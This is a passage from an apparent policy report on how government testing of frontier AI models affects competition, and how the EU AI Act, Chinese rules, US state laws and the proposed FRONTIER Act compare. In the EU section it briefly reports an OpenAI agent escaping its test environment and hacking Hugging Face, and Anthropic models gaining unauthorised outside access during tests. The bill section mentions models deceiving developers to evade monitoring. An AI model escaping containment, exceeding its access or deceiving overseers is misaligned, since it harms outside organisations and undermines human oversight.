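Assuming a 30-day delay may also be too pessimistic. Executive Order 14409 makes 30 days the maximum, and a developer can prepare its launch while the government examines the model, but only if it knows beforehand what the government will ask for. Some of the missed revenue would arrive later anyway, unless customers had gone to a competitor.

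### Influence over the rules

Large firms may also shape the rules in their own favour. In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry with enough political influence will use the state to keep out new competitors. He pointed out that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not let any new major airline start since the board's creation in 1938. Economists now call this regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase in the article.

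According to an essay in ProMarket, Stigler overclaimed in his best-known line, "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". The economist Sam Peltzman has since offered a milder version, which Conversable Economist (2022) summarises. Peltzman accepts that a rule can make people safer and still favour large firms. One of his examples is the American bank reform of 2010, whose costs led many smaller banks to leave the market. On this view, AI testing could be worth having even if it reduced competition.

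Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a related strategy in "Raising Rivals' Costs" (1983). A firm may support a rule that costs it money because the rule costs its competitors more. The competitors then charge more or sell less, and the firm can raise its own price. It gains if the rise in the market price is greater than the rise in its own average cost:

Δ*P* > Δ*AC*.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rule adds 2 cents to a leading developer's cost of answering a batch of requests and 40 cents to its competitors' cost. If the market price rises by 10 cents, the leader earns 8 cents more per batch right away, whereas driving competitors out with low prices would require it to sell at a loss first.

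A government test costs the same however many requests a model answers, so testing is more likely to discourage new firms from entering the market than to raise prices immediately. If only the leading developers have to be tested, testing instead favours their competitors, whose costs don't rise.

To show regulatory capture, a critic would need evidence that leading developers asked for terms that burden small firms more than large ones, and that officials then adopted those terms. To show that testing raises rivals' costs, the critic would need evidence that challengers pay more per model than the leaders do, and that the leaders then gain customers or raise prices.

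There are some signs that established developers have influence over the framework. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft. A person familiar with the August briefing told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the room. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, complained that outsiders have "no visibility" into who is shaping the framework. Anthropic also promised in June to provide staff and computing power for government tests, which a small developer would struggle to match if officials expected the same from everyone.

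But the large companies wanted different things. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, met Trump and the commerce secretary in the week before officials presented the framework, according to Axios. Nvidia makes open-weight models and sells the chips that run other companies' models, so it benefits from the exemption for open models. No public evidence links the meetings to the exemption. If lobbying did produce the exemption, it helped one of the world's largest companies but not the leading closed-model developers.

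A letter against restrictions on open-weight models shows the same split. Rigsby reports in *25 Tech Companies Urge U.S. Policymakers Not to Restrict Open-Weight AI Models* that its 25 signatories include Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and IBM. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign.

### The coalition letter and smaller developers

Twenty-eight organisations asked President Trump in a letter on September 9 to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation helped to organise the letter, and the signatories ranged from the conservative-leaning Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. They wrote that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture and make it harder for other developers' models to compete.

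The signatories presented this as a risk and gave no data on lost customers or delayed launches. They are all advocacy groups, as The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* notes, and no AI developer signed.

Most of the public complaints from smaller developers have been anonymous. Nolan reported that smaller and open-source labs feared the framework would favour closed models that looked "government-approved". Semafor reported industry concern that firms left out of the briefing might not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it. Small developers may be keeping quiet because they still hope for an invitation, but their anonymity makes the complaints hard to check.

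Reporters also differ on how many companies the officials left out. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, wrote that officials generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from the talks. But sources told Forlini of Fortune that "a variety of smaller companies" attended the August meeting. Officials may have invited a few small companies and left out the rest.

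The Next Web explains that this matters for competition because a company that knows the terms of a review can build for them, while others have to guess. In the example above, good planning could save the small developer up to $4.1 million, twice the cost of the test. According to the think tank Brookings, one of the most consistent findings in research on regulation is that uncertainty discourages investment, especially by smaller firms.

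A small developer that skips testing because it doesn't know the rules also takes a risk. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that industry executives have said skipping the review would be dangerous if someone later raised safety concerns. Anthropic had staff and contacts in Washington to negotiate the return of Fable 5, and other models to sell while it was offline. A small firm might have only one model and no staff or contacts in Washington.

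Officials could meet most of these complaints by briefing every developer that asks or by publishing the procedure.

### Early access and customers

Trusted partners can receive a covered model before other customers. A bank that gets a model a month early can use that month to connect the model to its systems and train staff. A competing developer that later launches a similar model has to persuade the bank to do that work again. Some customers may also take the government's involvement as a recommendation, even if officials don't intend one.

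Early access also affects competition among customers. A security company with the best model for finding software flaws can offer a service that its competitors can't match. Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Mowshowitz complained in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that at one point that summer more than 100 American institutions had Mythos while the public had neither Fable nor GPT-5.6 Sol.

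Anthropic was already choosing early customers through Project Glasswing before the order existed, so testing did not create this advantage. Officials might even give access more widely than a developer would.

A limited release also costs the developer sales. While OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a few companies, its other customers had to use an older model or go to a competitor. The longer the government restricts a leading model to a few partners, the more it helps competitors sell to everyone else.

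### The burden on the leaders

Under the reported framework, whether a model needs testing depends on its capability, not on the developer's size. Ramkumar's sources expected the framework to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They thought Meta and SpaceX, two very large companies, might not have to take part because their models were less capable. Axios likewise reported that many companies with less advanced systems would probably be left out.

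A small developer therefore faces no test until its model is among the best. By then it will probably have wealthy investors, because training such a model costs far more than testing it. The hardest case would be a small firm that builds a specialised hacking model, because it could meet the government's definition with little revenue and no experience of government reviews, like the small developer in the example.

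The government also does much of the testing itself, at taxpayers' expense, and its evaluators have classified knowledge that no start-up could buy. Anthropic could afford to pay outsiders to attack Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but a smaller firm may gain more from free expert testing because it can't afford much of its own.

A good test result might also help an unknown developer win customers. Testing makes buyers less uncertain about a product, but it makes entering the market slower and more expensive. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, studied this trade-off in medical devices, which require more testing in the United States than in Europe. In their model, American policy was close to the best balance, and Europe would have gained from more testing.

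AI developers can't get much of this benefit while CAISI keeps its results on American models private. CAISI's most detailed public reports on challengers are about Chinese developers, whose safeguards it found to be poor.

Tests that slow only the leading developers give others time to catch up. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones. If every leading model came out 30 days late and open models came out on time, the gap customers see would shrink by more than a fifth.

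The real effect might be smaller. A delay would also slow developers that train their models on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation, because they have to wait for that model's release. A leading developer may also keep using its new model for its own research during the review, unless the reported limits on employees' access apply to its staff.

### Open-weight models

Officials exempted open-weight models from the August framework. Some of the biggest companies make these models, as do the small developers many people associate with them. FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース12選* (2026), a Japanese newsletter, described three American releases in one week of October. Meta released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, to approved applicants. A day later the start-up Reflection released Beam, which has 501 billion parameters, under a licence that lets almost anyone use it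 freely. Nvidia added new models to its Nemotron series. The exemption covers all three companies' releases.

For Reflection, the exemption removes a possible cost and delay. Nolan reported that it could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders by reducing the regulatory obstacles they face. Open models already compete well on price. Mozilla, which supports open-source software, found that the best open model came within three points of the leading closed model on a widely used index, at 60% of the price.

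The exemption could also hurt open-weight developers. A cautious bank might prefer a closed model that the government has tested to a cheaper open one that it hasn't. Companies that work with open weights told Nolan they were unsure whether they could submit a model. This disadvantage is probably small while the test results stay private. It would grow if government agencies or insurers required a test, because open-weight developers might have no way to get one.

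A simple solution would be to let open-weight developers request a test if they want to reassure customers, and to keep the exemption for the rest. CAISI can also test an open model after release without the developer's help, as it did with GLM-5.2.

The exemption gives a developer that wants to avoid the review a reason to publish its model's weights, even though this is the one form of release it can't undo. The leading closed-model developers are unlikely to do this, because they would be giving away their most valuable product to save a few weeks. The choice would be easier for a company that earns its money from something else, such as chips or advertising.

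#### Chinese models

The open models that worry American officials most come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that a voluntary American review was "never going to be the right tool" for these models. Even if officials had included open models in the review, they would mainly have tested American ones.

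Leaving all open models out of testing still affects competition between the United States and China. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that the exclusion could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". If testing delays American closed models or makes them more expensive, some customers will choose a Chinese open model instead. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought the administration seemed more afraid of a "closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

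Some Democratic senators argued that this was already happening. In a letter before the August meeting, Kirsten Gillibrand criticised the administration's "unfocused, ad hoc approach to AI". She and other Senate Democrats claimed that unclear rules had led more American companies to use cheaper Chinese models, according to Fortune (2026). The lower price of those models could explain much of any such shift.

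Officials have considered other ways to restrict Chinese models. In 2025 they discussed an order that would have let American companies host them only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. The Commerce Department also considered putting the developers on its Entity List, which would in effect have cut off American access without a licence.

Restricting Chinese open models would hurt some of the small firms that critics of the testing framework want to protect. Nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies asked the administration not to restrict these models, according to AskFuzz, which credits Politico. Start-ups among them said the models were a cheap substitute for American services. A start-up that builds products on other companies' models benefits from any cheap model, while one that trains its own might welcome restrictions on its Chinese competitors.

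Officials have said they might extend the framework to open models. The effect on competition would then depend on the threshold for testing. A threshold near the frontier would leave out most small developers. A lower threshold, set to reach Chinese models, would cover many small American developers but probably no Chinese ones, because the scheme is voluntary.

### Measured effects of a privacy law

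The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits how companies collect and share personal data, took effect on May 25, 2018. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) measured how the regulation changed the market for outside services that websites use, such as advertising and visitor statistics.

Researchers scanned more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times between May and December 2018, using software that made each visit appear to come from France. Each scan recorded which companies' services the website loaded. In the two days before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, the average website used services from 14.5 companies. A week after the law took effect, that number was about 15% lower.

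Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated. Google and Facebook gained the most. By the end of the year both changes had disappeared overall, but the advertising market, which regulators watched most closely, was still 6.3% more concentrated.

Johnson and colleagues had no group of websites that the law clearly left unaffected, so they compared the same websites before and after the deadline. That makes their estimate for the first week more reliable than the one for December. Regulators also imposed no fines in this market until the end of 2020, and websites may have gone back to their old suppliers once they saw that nobody was enforcing the law.

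The study is relevant to AI mainly because it concerns customers' choices. Websites may have kept the large suppliers because those suppliers offered a better product or seemed less likely to cause legal trouble. A hospital or bank choosing an AI model could reason the same way and favour known developers, even if small ones paid nothing for testing.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. The GDPR bound every supplier that handled Europeans' personal data and exposed companies to fines of up to 4% of their worldwide revenue, whereas the American testing framework is voluntary and reaches only a few of the largest developers. The 17% increase therefore can't be used as a forecast for AI.

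### Measured effects of medical device approval

In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Stern (2017) compared FDA approval times for medical devices, which helps show whether the first product of its kind or later ones bear more of the burden. The first device of a new type spent 7.2 months, or 34%, longer in the approval process than the next firm's device of that type, which implies about 28 months for the first and 21 for the second.

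Clear published guidance shortened approvals, while the novelty of the technology explained little of the extra time. In an earlier version of the study, which used data from 1977 to 2007, Stern found that the FDA approved later devices about 40% faster once it had spelled out what an application should contain and how it would judge one.

Small firms tended to avoid being first to market with a new kind of medical device. Private companies with revenue under $500 million made 14% of the later devices but only 7% of the first of their kind, according to Fierce Biotech's *Study*. Stern thinks this fits with delays being more expensive for firms short of money. Earlier research on drugs found the opposite, an advantage for the first product, so the result does not hold for everything the FDA regulates.

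OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the first companies to go through AI testing, so they have to deal with inexperienced officials and vague definitions. Later developers could benefit from what both sides learn, but the later device makers gained from guidance that anyone could read. As long as the White House keeps its framework secret, only officials and the companies they have already reviewed can draw on that experience. A challenger that reaches the frontier in 2027 could face the same difficulties as the first companies while competing with firms that have been through several reviews.

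In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2023) compared types of medical device that the FDA had moved to a less strict category with similar types that it had not. A device in the strictest category needs clinical trials and costs an average of $75 million to get approved, compared with $24 million in the middle category. The $75 million is more than a year's revenue for the small developer in the example.

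After the FDA moved a type of medical device from the strictest category to the middle one, about ten times as many newcomers entered that market, while entry by firms that already had other approved devices rose fourfold. Prices for procedures that used the devices fell by 40% at the hospitals whose records were examined. Serious injuries and deaths did not rise significantly.

Rogers found that innovation increased most among small firms and those with the least experience of regulation. He concludes that skill in dealing with regulators stays with the firms that acquire it. This is probably the best evidence that testing could favour established AI developers, because the leading ones have worked with government evaluators since 2024.

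Rogers' numbers apply less well to AI. The FDA's strictest process takes years and can keep a product off the market, while an AI developer gives officials a model for up to 30 days and may release it whatever they find. The FDA also relaxed its rules only for established products whose risks it already understood. Frontier models gain new abilities every few months, so his finding on injuries is weak evidence about the danger of releasing them untested.

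### Direct evidence on AI testing

There is little direct evidence from AI yet, because the framework was only four months old in early December 2026, too new to have had much visible effect on market shares or the number of new developers. So far the government has placed the clearest burdens on two leading developers. It took Anthropic's best models off the market for 18 days and limited OpenAI's launch for 13 days. Meta released models without an agreement, and Reflection launched its first open model in October.

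These cases suggest that government intervention has hurt the leaders more than the challengers, at least in the short run. But both interventions went well beyond an ordinary test. They also reveal little about small developers that delayed a model or lost a customer because they didn't know the rules, losses that rarely make the news.

A better study would compare developers whose models score just above the government's threshold with developers whose models score just below it. The two groups would be similar in most ways except for testing, so a difference in their launch dates or sales would probably be due to the scheme. Outside researchers can't make this comparison now because the threshold and the list of covered models are secret.

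## What do laws already in force require?

Laws in the European Union and California require developers to assess the dangers of their own frontier models, but neither requires a government test before release. China requires a security assessment before a public launch, mainly to keep forbidden content out of a chatbot's answers. The EU comes closest to compulsory government testing for dangerous capabilities. Since August 2, 2026, its officials have been able to demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses.

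### Models covered by the EU AI Act

The AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties have taken effect in stages. The strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning they are capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The law presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. *Article 51* also lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body, designate other models with equivalent capabilities and change the threshold as technology improves.

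A developer can estimate its training computation *C* from the number of parameters *N* and the number of tokens *D* (words or pieces of words) in the training data:

*C* ≈ 6*ND*.

For example, training a model with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That is three times the EU threshold but less than a third of the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold used in Biden's revoked order and in American state laws. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

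Developers can check for themselves whether the European rules apply, because the threshold is based on the amount of computing used. But that amount is only a rough guide to danger. A small model trained specifically for hacking could fall below the threshold, while a much larger one might be mediocre at hacking.

Unlike the American framework, the Act does not exempt open-weight models from the systemic-risk duties, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

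### Testing by the developer

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* lists four main duties for developers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate the model using up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that enforces these rules), and protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattacks.

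The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists risks that include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. This range is much wider than that of Executive Order 14409, whose benchmark measures only hacking.

Under the Act, developers must tell the Commission when they know they are building such a model, but they do not need its approval to launch it.

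### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office can run its own evaluation to check whether a developer is complying when the developer's documents do not settle the matter, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Under Article 92 of the Act, a request for access to a model must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for refusing. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing.

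The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* added more detailed rules in July 2026. Officials can ask for access to the model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it, and for as much access as the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off logging of their activity, which makes it easier to keep test questions secret from a developer that hosts the model. Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months.

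If an evaluation raises serious concerns, the European Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it, under the Commission's *Article 93*. The Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists refusing access for an evaluation as a separate ground for a fine. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could therefore be fined up to $600 million for refusing access, even if its model were safe.

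In urgent cases, the July rules let the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. The Commission needs initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act and that there is a risk of serious damage. Before imposing a fine, it must give the developer at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings. Anthropic had no comparable opportunity to respond before the American export controls of June, but an urgent European order could also come before the developer had a full hearing.

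### Does the Act reach unreleased models?

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A developer could argue that the law therefore doesn't cover a model until it is released. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers say this exemption puts testing outside the Act's scope.

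Other parts of the law suggest that the Commission can test models before release. Developers must assess risks that arise from a model's development and notify the Commission while they are still building it. The power to keep a model off the market would also be much less useful if officials could not examine the model until it was on sale. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, likewise says the Commission can evaluate models before release. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. If the narrow reading is right, the AI Office has no power to test in the weeks before a launch, when CAISI and UK AISI do some of their most useful work.

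In July, an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. The European Commission is investigating both companies, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the first requests to developers of the most advanced models covered security, including whether the companies' test environments prevent models from escaping.

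### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office prefers to talk to companies first and uses its formal powers when "technical compliance dialogues are not sufficient", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that by September 1 the Commission had questioned more than 30 companies, mostly about safety and copyright. These requests come before any formal investigation and well before any fine or recall.

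Ten days later a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, reminded developers of the stronger powers, saying that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

European officials did not yet have these powers when they sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and they spent months asking before the company agreed in June 2026, according to Stan. Virkkunen had pointed out that access would become mandatory, where necessary, once the AI Office gained its full powers in August (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Anthropic may have agreed partly because it would soon have had little choice, but the timing alone can't prove this, and the company was also promising the American government more access that month.

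The AI Office has few people for this work. It employs 145 people, including 38 on its AI safety team and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). The Commission has asked for 38 more staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The office has far stronger legal powers than UK AISI but a smaller team for testing models, so it will probably have to rely on developers' own results or outside experts for most evaluations.

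### The Code of Practice

The EU AI Act sets broad duties, such as reducing systemic risks, but does not specify exactly how to meet them. The details are in the Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers can use the code to show compliance if they sign and follow it. Signing is voluntary, but developers that do not use the code must convince the Commission that they comply in some other way.

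The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to developers of systemic-risk models. Before releasing a model, signatories to that chapter must write a safety framework that explains when they will test it, which risks they will look for and how they will respond, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. They must also bring in independent outside evaluators, who do not have to come from a government, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

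Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. TechInformed noted that no Chinese company appeared on the early list of signatories.

Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainties and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as quoted in TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. This objection has some basis, since a detailed code can commit a company to steps that a court might not find the law requires. But by refusing to sign, Meta gave up the most predictable way to prove that it complies with the Act.

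When the code came out, observers expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines (Bertuzzi, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025)). The evidence so far is mixed. Virkkunen said that some developers received no request for information because they had already been in close dialogue with the Commission (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026)). But OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies Euronews identified as under investigation, had both signed the code.

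The enforcement steps reported by early December were requests for information, so refusing to sign the code seems to have brought Meta some extra paperwork and legal risk, but no fine. These consequences are milder than many people might expect, although the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months.

By the earlier test for a de facto mandate, Meta could decline the code without serious consequences because the code is only one way to meet a duty that binds it anyway. Meta still has to evaluate its systemic-risk models and give the AI Office access on request. By contrast, a developer that declines an American test avoids being tested, at least until officials respond. Europe therefore puts less pressure on companies to join its voluntary code, even though its law is much stricter.

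### China's checks before launch

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* took effect in August 2023. A company must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it offers the public in mainland China a service that can influence opinion or mobilise people. Such services include most public chatbots. The rules do not apply to a model that a company develops but does not offer to the public there.

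In China, a company cannot lawfully launch a covered service until the regulator accepts its filing, so in practice this is an approval system. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process. Companies that break the rules risk suspension of their service and penalties under the country's cybersecurity and data laws.

A technical document from February 2024 explained what to test, and a national standard replaced it in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, the company or an assessor it hires draws questions from a bank of at least 2,000, covering 31 kinds of risk, including subversion of state power, discrimination, breaches of business secrets and violations of privacy. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of sampled questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of those that it should answer. The 5% limit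 stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything political. Officials can then try the service themselves.

The Chinese assessment is very different from testing for weapons-related capabilities. It checks the answers users get from a finished service with its filters on, whereas CAISI and UK AISI also test models without filters. A model could pass the Chinese test and still be very good at finding software flaws. A 90% pass rate would also be far too low for questions about nerve agents, because even one correct answer in ten could do great harm.

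The two kinds of test can give opposite impressions of the same company. Moonshot AI must follow the Chinese rules for its public chatbot, but CAISI and UK AISI found that the safeguards on its Kimi K3 did not stop the model from attempting cyberattacks.

### American state laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act are due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as using the same basic template.

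The main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. The laws let developers choose most of the safety tests.

The laws differ most on incidents, penalties and audits, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while the other two states can impose up to $3 million for repeated violations. A $1 million fine is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, while the EU Act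 allows fines of up to 3%.

Illinois is the first state to require yearly audits by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement starts in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Levi and colleagues describe an audit of the developer's compliance with the law, although the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* describes an audit of the models. An auditor could find full compliance with a company's published framework without measuring how good the company's model is at hacking. Illinois does not license the auditors.

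California, New York and Illinois do not require a government test before release. California makes developers disclose how they use outside standards, and it lets state officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting. New York and Illinois follow California's structure closely and probably treat federal standards in much the same way. These provisions give a future federal testing standard a place in state law, but they do not require a company to take a CAISI test. Congress could also override the state laws, as a bipartisan draft bill proposes to do for three years.

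### Britain and Germany

Britain has kept testing voluntary, and its institute cannot penalise anyone. This may help the institute get access to unreleased models, because developers are more likely to share confidential information with scientists than with officials who could use it to fine them. The legal think tank LawAI (2026) discusses this concern in its study of Germany's plans.

Germany's National Security Council decided on June 8, 2026, to set up a similar AI security institute. It began as a "virtual" institute, with staff from the federal cybersecurity office and the Federal Network Agency, and was operating by early August. The government wants it to provide scientific expertise and stay separate from the bodies that enforce the AI Act. That will be difficult at first, because both parent agencies have enforcement powers. The network agency could in theory use information a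 developer had shared voluntarily to ask the Commission to act against that developer.

LawAI suggests sharing only general findings with the two agencies. It also argues for a state-owned company that could pay higher salaries than an ordinary German agency. Proposals for the institute's annual budget range from €60 million to at least €75 million, close to what UK AISI receives. Its permanent legal form, its location and the full range of risks it will study remain undecided. Germany evidently thinks voluntary testing is still needed alongside a binding European law, partly because national security remains a matter for each member state.

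### The rules side by side

| | Binding? | Who tests? | When? | Power to block? | What is covered? | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order and framework | No | Government | Before release | Not under the order | Closed models with advanced cyber abilities | None |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Developer; AI Office can also test | Before and after; AI Office's reach before release disputed | Yes | Over 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or designated | 3% of revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
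| China | Yes | Company or hired assessor; regulator checks | Before public launch | Yes | Public services that can influence opinion | Suspension, plus penalties under other laws |
| California | Yes | Developer | Report due by release | No | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $500 million revenue | $1 million per violation |
| New York and Illinois (from 2027) | Yes | Developer; Illinois adds a compliance auditor in 2028 | Report due by release; Illinois audit yearly | No | As in California | $3 million per repeated violation |
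| Britain | No | UK AISI | Before and after | No | Models the institute chooses by risk | None |

In 2026, a government's formal power to block a model did not reliably predict whether it would do so. The United States took two models offline, although its testing order gives it no power to do this. The European Commission has that power in writing but was still asking questions.

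## Should a law replace the voluntary scheme?

The main bipartisan bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, would leave government testing voluntary but require private audits and let the commerce secretary suspend a dangerous model. OpenAI has proposed a compulsory government test that cannot block a release, while Anthropic wants the government to be able to stop models that fail. The White House has so far preferred self-regulation, and in September it signed an accord supporting that approach with AI executives.

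### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026, with two more members from each party. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents it as a single national standard for catastrophic risk. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer's duties grow with its size. Developers in each tier of the table also have the duties of the tiers listed above it.

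| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Report on each new model by its release; report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework; register; have a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Have a licensed outside body assess its safety continuously |

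All three tiers apply only to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The revenue threshold for a large developer is much lower than the $500 million a year in the state laws, so the bill would cover some heavily funded start-ups that those laws miss. But a developer has to pass both the revenue and the spending thresholds, so a laboratory with no products to sell would be exempt from the audits however much it spent.

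Officials could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them. That is a weakness, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If a model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations became dangerous, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

### Audits by private bodies

The yearly audit of a large developer would check whether the company follows its own safety framework. A company with lax rules could pass easily, although officials would also have to set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

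Very large developers would face a stricter examination. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body that the Commerce Department licenses after reviewing its methods and its independence from the AI industry. The verifier would report at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit the findings first. The developer would then have 14 days to describe its fixes, and the verifier another seven days to judge whether they were adequate. The developer would also have to publish a redacted report within 30 days.

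These assessments would include models that a company uses only internally, which the American testing framework does not cover. They would not be required before each release, so a developer could launch several models between reports.

The verifier's central question is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In the simplest case, with benefits *B*, a possible catastrophe of size *H* and a probability *p* that the model contributes to it, the developer passes if

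*B* > *pH*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and that the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The model passes if *p*, the chance of the catastrophe, is below 5%. No current test can reliably distinguish a 4% chance from a 6% chance, so the result would depend heavily on the verifier's judgement. The standard could also allow a release that many people would consider reckless, such as one with a 4% risk of a trillion-dollar disaster.

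Developers would choose and pay their verifiers, which creates a conflict of interest. The bill's main safeguard is that officials would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored the advice. Victims of a disaster could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, not for carelessness.

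The bill does not mention CAISI. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the rules and license the verifiers, and no developer would have to give the government an unreleased model. CAISI could continue its voluntary tests. Giving a model to an outside evaluator would not count as deploying it, so a test would not require the developer to publish its release report early.

### Incident reports and penalties

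Developers of every size would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department. If the incident threatened someone's life or could cause serious injury, they would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents would include theft of a model's weights, loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it would not count.

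Large developers would also send the government a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. This could warn officials earlier than a test just before release, because a developer may use a model internally for some time before selling it.

The maximum penalty for most violations is $1 million, but each day of a continuing violation counts separately. A developer that went a year without a required audit could owe $365 million, or 1.8% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion. That is far more than California's maximum of $1 million per violation, though less than the 3% that the European Union can impose.

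### Emergency orders

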